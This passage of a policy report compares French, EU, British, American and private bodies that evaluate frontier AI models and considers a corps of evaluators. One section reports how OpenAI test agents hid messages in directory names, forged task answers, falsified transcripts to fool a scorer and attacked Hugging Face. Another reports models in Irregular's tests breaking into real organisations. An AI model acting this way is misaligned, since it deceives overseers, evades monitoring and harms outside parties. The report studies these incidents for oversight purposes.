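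### A federation without legal status

In May 2024 France, nine other countries and the EU signed a declaration in Seoul that committed them to a network of AI safety institutes. Six of the ten countries had named an institute by July, but France had not. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, a think-tank report from 2024, said that France had fallen behind Britain, the United States and Singapore. It recommended creating an evaluation centre that year and a full authority later. France was nevertheless the first EU member state to join the network, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*.

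The government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris. Two bodies steer it: the SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security for the prime minister, and the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for business. Its four members are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science institute; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government service that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. According to the official announcement in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, their job is to analyse risks to national security, support AI regulation and test how well models perform.

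The announcement also ruled out creating a new legal structure. LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) concluded that the institute would mostly give advisory opinions. Without legal status, INESIA presumably cannot employ anyone itself, so its evaluators would remain on the staff of the four members. INESIA projects have to compete with those members' other work.

LNE and ANSSI bring useful experience. LNE has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems (LNE, 2025). In February 2025, 19 international partners signed ANSSI's analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems. A laboratory like LNE knows how to build a fair test and repeat a measurement, but it would still need people who know elicitation.

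### The programme for 2026 and 2027

INESIA took a year to publish its first work programme. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, four of which support regulation. INESIA will give testing tools to the at least 16 French regulators that enforce the AI Act. The DGE will hold quarterly meetings on changes to the rules. ANSSI and PEReN will build an open library for checking software that detects AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In the fourth project, SEPIA, ANSSI leads the development of security tests that outside auditors will carry out on products containing AI.

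SEPIA follows a familiar French pattern in which the state writes the method, private parties do much of the work, and engineers in a public agency check that they do it properly. This could work well for ordinary AI products, which many companies sell and which change more slowly than frontier models.

Three other projects concern the most powerful models. One should produce an independent view of their risks, another covers AI agents, and the third is meant to strengthen France's position in the international network. LeMagIT points out that on the most serious dangers, such as hacking and biological or nuclear weapons, outsiders mostly have to accept the developers' assessments. INESIA wants to change this, but its members planned to start by choosing relevant research, reviewing ways to reduce the risks and assembling test data. AISI was already designing simulated networks for its cyber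 tests in 2025.

In November 2026, Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, still spoke of France's own tests as a goal. Asked what criteria an evaluator should use, he referred to the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said the real question was how France could have its own criteria. Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse* also reports that he expects developers to take an interest in talking to French evaluators once they have their own test benches. He wants closer relations with the developers, who may refuse to share information such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

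France therefore needs good tests to gain access to developers' models, but it also needs that access to develop the tests. It can begin without the developers' help, though, because Mistral, the leading French AI company, publishes many models that anyone can download, as do DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. A French team could build a reputation by testing these models before asking OpenAI or Anthropic for access to theirs, so lack of access only partly explains the slow start.

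Testing Mistral would also show whether INESIA is independent. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, ranked Mistral last of nine developers for its management of AI risks. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports Mistral's reply that the ranking penalises models that users can modify and add their own safeguards to. An evaluation by a French public body would be a good way to settle the matter. However, the DGE exists to help French business, and the government announced INESIA partly to make France a world leader in AI. The defence ministry's AI agency, which helps with SEPIA, also manages the armed forces' agreement with Mistral. The French nuclear industry had similar links in the 1970s.

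### Where the corps engineers are

The number of INESIA evaluators who belong to a state engineering corps is hard to determine because they are spread across four organisations that also employ researchers and other staff. Individual names give only a rough idea. Inria's Francis Bach is a mining engineer, and an armament engineer, Walter Arnaud, has led the state's digital directorate since June 2026. According to Clubic's *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (2026), the directorate will become an authority for AI and digital technology in January 2027 and will decide which uses of AI to allow in ministries. That work is important but does not involve testing frontier models.

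Even a complete list of leaders would be weak evidence of who does the evaluating. The Corps des Mines trains people to run organisations, so its members could head all four bodies that make up INESIA while contract staff and academics built every test. Job notices would be better evidence if they showed that the evaluators' posts were open to corps engineers and whether any took them.

France has several technical corps but is still short of specialists. Alliancy's *La cyberdéfense de l’État face à une double menace* reports that state representatives mentioned difficulty recruiting for cyber defence at a press briefing in September 2026. ANSSI also expects much more work. A bill that Parliament has yet to pass would impose security duties on about 15,000 organisations, and Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reports that ANSSI would be responsible for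 checking them. The defence ministry is also opening a separate centre in Rennes to help allied armed forces design, buy and evaluate military AI. It is expected to be operational during 2027, according to Clubic's *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (2026). A small number of experts could be divided among all these tasks.

Money may be another obstacle. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit office, found that the state had programmed €1.1 billion for AI between 2023 and 2025, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35 percent of it by the end of June 2025. The budget bill for 2027 has no line for AI, although the prime minister had promised an extra €655 million in June. These figures cover research, training and business support, so they are only indirect evidence about INESIA's resources, but they suggest that the French state's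 announcements about AI are a poor guide to what it will spend.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has the legal powers that INESIA and AISI lack. A company must tell the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the model's risks.

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce these duties in three stages, which Christoph (2026) describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It first asks for documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must provide access, which can include the source code. If the Office then finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require safeguards, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal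 from the EU. Before using the stronger powers, it can hold a formal dialogue with the company and make any resulting promises legally binding.

The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. Sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to provide information or access. Christoph puts it at 1 percent of turnover, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico, puts it at 3 percent, which matches the text of the Act.

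The Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, monitoring and independent evaluation. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Lawyers can judge whether a summary is missing, but judging whether a company's account of its own evaluation is convincing requires somebody with experience of testing models.

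The Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so the Office has less control than a nuclear regulator, which can withhold a licence. The Office also has little power over a model that nobody offers in the EU. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos, and the company took the model offline until the ban ended later that month. If the American government issued a similar order again, the Office might have no model to test.

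### Thirty-six people, more or less

Published counts of the staff who supervise the most advanced models range from about 35 to more than 40. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36, and tportal gives 37. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The counts may treat vacancies and administrative staff differently. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, describes 38 people as an addition to the Office, but they are probably the same unit because the number is so close to the others.

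On any of these counts the unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff. Outside estimates of what it needs are much higher. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, a class that includes frontier models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 for the compliance and safety units together. Both want strict enforcement, and not every supervisor needs to be an evaluator. But a recent change to the Act adds to the Office's duties by making it responsible for many AI products that the model developers build themselves.

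In September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. Two months later, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported plans for another 53, mostly to handle the new duties. By August 2026 the Office had about 145 people, a net gain of roughly 20. It may have had to wait for the new law before filling some of the posts, and some new recruits replaced people who left.

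Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives several reasons for the slow growth. Recent advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. The top of that range is about £90,000, which AISI pays at the second of its five technical levels. EU staff pay little tax, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller, but the Commission's fixed pay scales rule out anything like AISI's technical allowance. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

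Recruits must also be EU citizens, and the Commission likes to keep a balance among 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says the pool of European AI specialists is already very small. Many have moved to the United States, and others prefer London or Paris to Brussels. At least two members of the Office left for AISI in 2025.

The Office has nonetheless hired some good people. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. The Office had more trouble finding leaders. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and has spent his career in the EU civil service, working on issues such as telecommunications and mobile roaming prices, but has not worked directly on AI safety. The French corps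 would have supplied someone much like him, a scientist with long experience of government who learns the field on the job.

The Office can turn to outsiders for deeper expertise. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser. That post was still empty in September 2025, nine months after applications closed. The panel resembles the permanent groups that advise France's nuclear regulator, but the regulator also had IRSN to do its analysis. The EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos, gives the Office some similar support. The Office can also commission outside evaluations, but it will need to be an informed buyer.

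### How much the corps explains

| | INESIA | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Federation of four bodies | Part of the European Commission | Part of a government department |
| Power to demand a model | None | Since August 2026 | None |
| People for frontier models | Drawn from its members | About 35–40 in the safety unit | More than 100 technical staff |
| National corps to draw on | Yes | No | No |

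As far as is publicly known, the French corps have not given France a capacity for frontier evaluation comparable with AISI's. The SGDSN and ANSSI do much of their work in secret and may have tested models without disclosing it. But Sportisse would have had little reason to treat French test benches as a goal in November 2026 if INESIA's members had already had a mature set.

The French case is weak evidence against a corps of AI evaluators, because the government never asked its engineers to become one. The government also started late, gave INESIA no legal status and divided its leadership between two bodies. AISI had £100 million at the start and a prime minister who wanted results, and it would probably have moved faster than INESIA even if Britain had also had a Corps des Mines. The French case does count against the idea that a country with a corps can simply redirect it when a new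 technology appears. The mining engineers began stamping boilers in 1823 because a royal ordinance required it. The government issued no comparable order for engineers to test AI models, and without one the corps were slow to create digital careers.

The AI Office's hiring difficulties are a better argument for training specialists in advance. Its mandate is clear, but it could not hire quickly under the Commission's rules. A European corps could recruit students who already met the citizenship requirement and train them before the Office needed them. The fixed pay scales would still apply, and every member state would want a share of the corps's places.

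France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to work together on evaluating advanced models and to strengthen the AI Office's expertise. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) notes that they announced no projects or funding. France could cheaply send a few corps engineers to the AI Office in Brussels each year. The Corps des Mines already plans its members' first posts, and the engineers would gain access to models that INESIA has no power to demand.

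## Private evaluators, contractors and government-sponsored laboratories

The European AI Office buys some of the expertise it has struggled to hire. It contracts METR, an American non-profit that studies the most capable AI agents, to help assess whether people could lose control of AI systems. METR also tests models in cooperation with the companies that build them, and AISI is one of its funders.

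Outside evaluators work under three kinds of arrangement, which people often confuse because one organisation can take part in several. An AI company can engage an evaluator to test its own model. A government agency can pay a contractor for a particular job, as AISI did when SpecterOps helped build its cyber ranges. An agency can also sponsor a private laboratory for many years and give it most of its work. The arrangement usually determines who chooses the tests and who can stop the evaluators from publishing their findings.

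### How METR, Apollo Research and Irregular work

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular see unreleased models because the developers agree to show them. METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which seems stricter than its earlier rule. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

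METR refuses the companies' money, but this does not give it a right to publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for what companies and governments share with it. METR did its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude, under non-disclosure agreements. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call these tests audits, because it had too little access for a proper evaluation and no right to tell outsiders the results.

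Apollo Research specialises in research on scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its findings appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which Apollo also tested pre-release versions.

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. It expected demand for evaluations to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. It has since taken money from investors and is developing software to monitor AI coding agents, mainly for companies that build or use the most advanced ones. Apollo could therefore end up evaluating the models of its own software customers. As a safeguard, it has reserved one of its three board seats for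 an independent director who may put the mission above other considerations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) also argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in older industries.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv that runs simulated cyberattacks for AI developers. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. Its staff numbers and its terms with the developers do not appear to be public.

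The other two organisations are small. METR names 25 technical staff on its website, and Apollo listed 27 in July 2026, some of whom may work on its software. Together they have about half as many technical staff as AISI.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The best example of independent work inside an AI company is METR's study of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

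Some of these agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages by writing them as directory names. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to forge the answers to their tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, and METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts.

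Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated for six days at OpenAI. The company had planned only one two-day visit. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. Many had parts missing, and METR estimates that they contained a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. METR significantly revised its report after each return visit. An evaluator who had relied on the first set would have understood the attack much less well.

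METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. The two organisations agreed that METR would answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for preventing another one, which a government would probably ask about first. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed METR to print only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

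METR could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the attackers because OpenAI had deactivated it. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the team to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent. These agents made errors that METR took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR also could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied.

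METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the team knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR was unusually frank in acknowledging that this had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It still published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

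A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and wanted a law to compel companies that refused. METR also wants broader access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers misbehaving, and wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

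### The tests that reached real companies

In 2026, while Irregular was testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with the models' safeguards switched off, the models broke into outside organisations' systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular had left the test environments connected to the internet. In one test, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the domain of a real website.

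The parties describe the cause slightly differently. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems. Meta blamed a configuration error by the testing firm. Irregular replied that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no "current open issues". This is a fair technical point but a weak defence, because the company was responsible for closing the connection.

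Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it can contain them better, according to Semafor's source. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, regards this as a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, a competing testing firm, was more sympathetic and thought evaluators probably needed new best practices.

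The Hugging Face attack came from tests that OpenAI ran on its own systems, and was separate from the OpenAI incident involving Irregular, which OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. Some coverage confused the two, including eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, which lists the Hugging Face attack as the first of three incidents with a common supplier. AISI's agents also attacked real people that July, during tests that the institute ran itself, so a government can't avoid such accidents simply by keeping its tests in-house. Sharing one contractor does make accidents more likely to spread, because a mistake in the contractor's standard set-up can affect every customer.

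### The informed buyer problem

A government agency needs to know a good deal about evaluations before it can buy one. Suppose a ministry asks a contractor whether a new model could break into a hospital's network. The ministry has to specify how much computing time each attempt should get, which tools the model may use and how the contractor will check for cheating. If the price is fixed, the contractor saves money whenever it cuts an attempt short. It might then report no successes in ten attempts. By the same Wilson calculation that applies to AISI's results, that is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28 percent. A ministry with no staff who knew this might tell hospitals that they were safe.

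Expertise also helps only if the buyer applies it. Anthropic has some of the world's best AI engineers but still failed to make sure that its testing partner had disconnected the internet.

French armament engineers debated a version of this problem at a conference in Paris in November 2016. Their association, CAIA, published the proceedings as *L'État a-t-il encore besoin de grands corps d'ingénieurs* (2016). Alain Bovis, who chaired the organising committee, said the state's engineers had moved from "faire" (doing the work) to "faire faire" (having others do it). He asked whether they still needed the same level of expertise in this new role and, if so, how they could maintain it as the companies they supervised grew more independent of the state.

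Alain Bugat, then president of France's Academy of Technologies, wanted the state to be a strong client. French construction law distinguishes the client who commissions a project from the firm that designs and manages it. Bugat thought officials often made a fatal error by assuming that an experienced firm could make up for a weak client. He complained that under the usual contracts, the managing firm's fee rose with the project's total cost and the firm rarely paid a penalty if things went wrong, so it had no interest in keeping suppliers' prices down. A contractor that charged for each AI test it ran would have a similar reason to run many easy ones.

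François Lureau, a former head of the arms procurement agency, agreed that the state needed engineers but told an audience full of corps members that the corps were "un peu daté", a bit dated. The agency had about 4,500 engineers and needed more. Lureau did not think its engineers had to belong to a corps, and he wanted everyone who joined as an engineer to have a chance of reaching the top. When he was young, about 200 graduates of the École polytechnique entered the state corps each year. By 2016 the number was falling towards 50, which did not worry him.

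Lureau's argument applies well to AI. A government could become an informed buyer by hiring experienced evaluators and giving them good careers, without creating a separate body for a select few. But those evaluators would have to keep running tests, because knowledge of elicitation goes out of date so quickly that an official who only managed contracts would soon be unable to judge the contractors' work. AISI avoids this problem by doing much of its own testing. The AI Office has fewer people available for testing.

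### A national AI laboratory

The United States has long used federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) for research that no agency could do alone. These are private laboratories that work for a sponsoring agency over the long term. A university, non-profit organisation or company runs each centre and employs its staff, so civil service pay limits do not apply. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. In 2011 the National Academies recommended a mission to bring back samples from Mars. NASA then decided to send a new rover, which the laboratory built and now operates.

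The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory of this kind for AI. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory, which would evaluate models, develop standards, look for security risks and advise on export controls. It would work closely with the department's testing centre, which has since been renamed CAISSI.

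Pay is a central argument for the plan. The federation estimates that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The 2025 cap was $195,200, so this means about $390,000 for a new PhD and at least $976,000 for a senior researcher. The federation thinks a laboratory could compete for these people, partly because it would let them publish and choose important scientific problems. Many leading researchers in industry have looked for university posts at much lower salaries for this freedom.

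The prototype the federation describes, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times the testing centre's regular budget. The federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence FFRDC with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That comparison probably understates the laboratory's cost, because it allows about $186,000 per person for everything, including computers and offices, which is less than the federal cap on salary alone. At the $350,000 that IFP allows for each specialist at the testing centre, 700 people would cost $245 million. Not all of them would be AI specialists, but the laboratory would also need millions of dollars' worth of computing.

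To set up an FFRDC, the sponsor has to show that no existing laboratory can do the work, publish notices over 90 days, and find an organisation without conflicts of interest to run it. The Commerce Department's cybersecurity FFRDC took 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract with MITRE, the non-profit that operates it. By comparison, AISI had more than 30 technical staff within about a year of its start as a taskforce. An FFRDC would still be quicker than training a corps, but it would recruit from the same small group of specialists as other employers.

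Federal rules also require the sponsor to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work objectively. The federation expects the testing centre to provide that expertise. If the centre has about 30 people, as its budget suggests, each would have to oversee about 23 people at a laboratory of 700. Naval Reactors manages with one person at headquarters for every 16 at its laboratories, so the ratio is not absurd. But the centre has many other duties, and the laboratory could offer the centre's best people more money, so the government might be left with nobody able to check the laboratory's work.

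Other FFRDCs have had trouble with their sponsors. The Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and this led to complaints of micromanagement. Critics have also accused agencies of renewing contracts without properly considering alternatives, and laboratories of drifting into work outside their mission. A panel convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which itself runs such centres, thought the best sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them.

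An FFRDC would give evaluators some political protection, since the president could not dismiss a contractor's employees as he removed the testing centre's director in April. The Commerce Department would still choose the laboratory's priorities and decide whether to renew its agreement, which can last no more than five years. The federation presents freedom to publish as an attraction of the job but does not propose a legal right to it. It also wants the laboratory both to help American companies export AI and to find the security risks in their models, aims that would conflict if a model tested badly.

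### Audit laws and embedded evaluators

Private evaluators may soon have many more customers. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the four layers of checks they promised: controls on each model, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to supervise both. The accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these promises into law.

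Some states have moved sooner. Illinois will require safety audits from 2028, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would also provide for independent evaluation. Investors may want audits too. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, now runs a non-profit institute that promotes them. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he suggests that firms investing billions of dollars in AI companies should want an independent check on safety. An AI company that went public without one could face shareholder lawsuits if something went wrong.

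One argument *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes for private audits is that society would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise. This is right up to a point, because private firms can hire faster and pay more. But the state still needs people who can recognise a bad auditor. If California approves auditors based on their paperwork, it will face the informed buyer problem again, made worse because the AI companies will probably be paying the auditors.

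Some evaluators think occasional audits would come too late. Apollo Research pointed out in September that testing the final version of a model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. It wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company for a long period with the same access as employees. Naval Reactors has long stationed its own engineers at shipyards for similar reasons. METR's experience at OpenAI supports Apollo's argument, since METR's account improved each time it went back. Apollo would presumably supply some of these evaluators, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

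Two of the leading companies have agreed in principle to accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. The value of these promises will depend on their terms. Evaluators who could see everything but had to let the company edit their reports would be in much the same position as METR was in August.

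### Competition for the same people

How much auditors compete with governments for staff will depend on what the auditors do. Under the accord, auditors would check that a company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly. Much of this resembles the security auditing that large firms already do, and an experienced security auditor could learn the rest without knowing how to elicit a model's full abilities. Embedded evaluators would need that rarer skill. If each of the six companies that signed the accord took in ten embedded evaluators, 60 people would be needed, more than all the technical staff that METR and Apollo together list.

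AISI and the American testing centre also want these people. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the company would recruit specialists in research, policy and national security in the second half of the year. METR finds recruitment hard for the same reason that governments do. Barnes explained that pay at AI companies was rising so quickly that METR's hiring depended partly on how much money it could raise. The field is small enough that Greenblatt, who came to the Hugging Face investigation from Redwood Research, is now on METR's list of technical staff.

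Audit laws could make this competition harder for governments. Once companies have to buy audits, audit firms can charge more and pay their staff more, while civil service pay stays the same. In the longer run, more people should learn the work as the market grows, and some of them may later join a government. Few of these people are likely to be trained in time for the Illinois deadline. The first master's students on America's CyberAICorps scholarships will graduate only that year, and they will owe the government about two years' work just as private auditors start looking for staff.

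## How a corps of AI evaluators would compare in numbers and design

No precedent or current testing body does well on all six criteria. For cases outside AI, depth means skill in their own field. A good mark for cost means the arrangement is cheap for the government.

| Case | Speed of build-up | Depth of skill | Retention | Independence from industry | Protection from political pressure | Cost |
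|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps des Mines | Poor: 18 entrants a year, three years' training | Fair: strong science, little specialist teaching | Good: most leavers serve 6–12 years | Poor: 40–60% later join companies | Fair: permanent status, but ministries direct the work | Fair: pays trainees for three years |
| French nuclear regulator | Poor: 12 years to reach 170 staff | Good: could call on a large expert institute | Unclear: no count of departures | Fair: gave way in the 1970s, firmer later | Good: independent commissioners since 2006 | Poor: needs the expert institute too |
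| Naval Reactors | Good: submarine at sea in under seven years | Good: training almost entirely on reactors | Fair: five years owed, later rate unknown | Good: controls the contracts | Good: eight-year term for the director | Poor: needs nearly 8,000 laboratory staff |
| Talpiot | Fair: over three years to a first class | Good: severe selection, then a science degree | Fair: six years' work, then most leave | Fair: no company job until service ends | Unclear: much of the work is secret | Unclear: much of the work is secret |
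| CyberCorps | Fair: up to three years' study | Fair: mostly bachelor's and master's degrees | Poor: obligation of only two or three years | Fair: graduates can soon join companies | Poor: hiring freeze left graduates without posts | Good: uses existing universities |
| US Tech Force | Good: about 500 people in 11 months | Fair: early-career engineers, mostly in IT | Poor: two-year terms | Poor: partners include OpenAI and xAI | Poor: short appointments | Good: no long training |
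| AISI | Good: over 100 technical staff in about three years | Good: hires experienced specialists | Unclear: no published turnover | Fair: critical reports, but voluntary access | Poor: ministers can change its priorities | Fair: £66 million a year |
| CAISSI | Poor: roughly 30 staff after three years | Good: widely respected specialists | Unclear: lost two directors in 2026 | Fair: strict share rules, but voluntary access | Poor: had to stop publishing | Good: $10 million a year, probably too little |
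| INESIA | Poor: a year to its first programme | Unclear: staff spread over four bodies | Unclear: too new | Fair: business directorate helps steer it | Poor: no legal status | Good: uses existing staff |
| EU AI Office | Poor: 35–40 people for frontier models | Fair: good recruits, outside help | Unclear: at least two left for AISI | Good: can demand access by law | Fair: duties fixed by law, but part of the Commission | Fair: fixed pay scales |
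| Private evaluators | Good: no civil service hiring rules | Good: work inside AI companies | Unclear: little published | Poor: companies control access | Good: ministers can't dismiss them | Good: donors or companies often pay |
| FFRDC | Fair: 17 months to set one up | Good: can pay above the federal cap | Unclear: no AI laboratory yet | Fair: the agency pays, not the companies | Fair: agency can end the agreement | Poor: $130–245 million a year at full size |

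These marks are rough judgements, and several are open to dispute. Still, none of the twelve does well on both speed and retention. Naval Reactors comes closest, but it had the advantage of buying the machines it judged. Little is known about how long evaluators stay at the bodies that test AI models today, so the argument that a corps would keep them longer depends on evidence from other fields.

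### A staffing model

Suppose a government admits 50 trainees a year and none drop out. They train for two years, then owe five years' service, and 30 percent stay for exactly five more. This example illustrates how slowly a corps would grow and which assumptions matter most, but it is not a forecast.

| Year | Serving staff if nobody stays on | If 30% stay on | If 60% stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
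| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 8 | 250 | 265 | 280 |
| 10 | 250 | 295 | 340 |
| 12 onwards | 250 | 325 | 400 |

In the middle case, the corps settles at 325 people, of whom 250 (50 × 5) are working off their obligation and 75 (15 × 5) have chosen to stay. That is about three times AISI's technical staff. A government that wanted only the 184 people IFP recommends for the American centre could admit 28 a year.

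The length of the service obligation affects the size of the corps more than the share who stay on does. CyberCorps requires one year of service per year of scholarship. On those terms, a two-year course would lead to two years' service, and the same corps would have only 175 people (50 × 2 + 15 × 5). But the model assumes a longer obligation, two and a half years per year of scholarship, which may put applicants off. In *An Assessment of Options for Strengthening DoD's Digital Engineering Workforce*, a study for the Pentagon, Graham, Davis and colleagues (2022) worried that even two years of service per year of scholarship could discourage students.

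The 30 percent figure is a guess that falls between two very different experiences. Graham and colleagues report that the Pentagon has often struggled to keep graduates of its SMART science scholarships once their obligation ends. Some disliked the pay or the work culture, and others had been sent to jobs far from home. But Kuang (2026), who directs the U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, reports in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87 percent of the 71 people who finished it in summer 2026 were staying in full-time government jobs. It is too early to know whether they will stay for five years. They also worked on improving government websites and databases, which doesn't attract the kind of job offers that experience of testing frontier models would.

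The corps would be short of experienced people for a long time. AISI associates its hardest cyber tasks with ten years' experience, and nobody in the corps would have that much until year 11, even counting the two years of training. From year 12, about 30 of the 325 would have it. The government would have to hire its first senior evaluators from elsewhere, if only to teach the others.

### What the corps would cost

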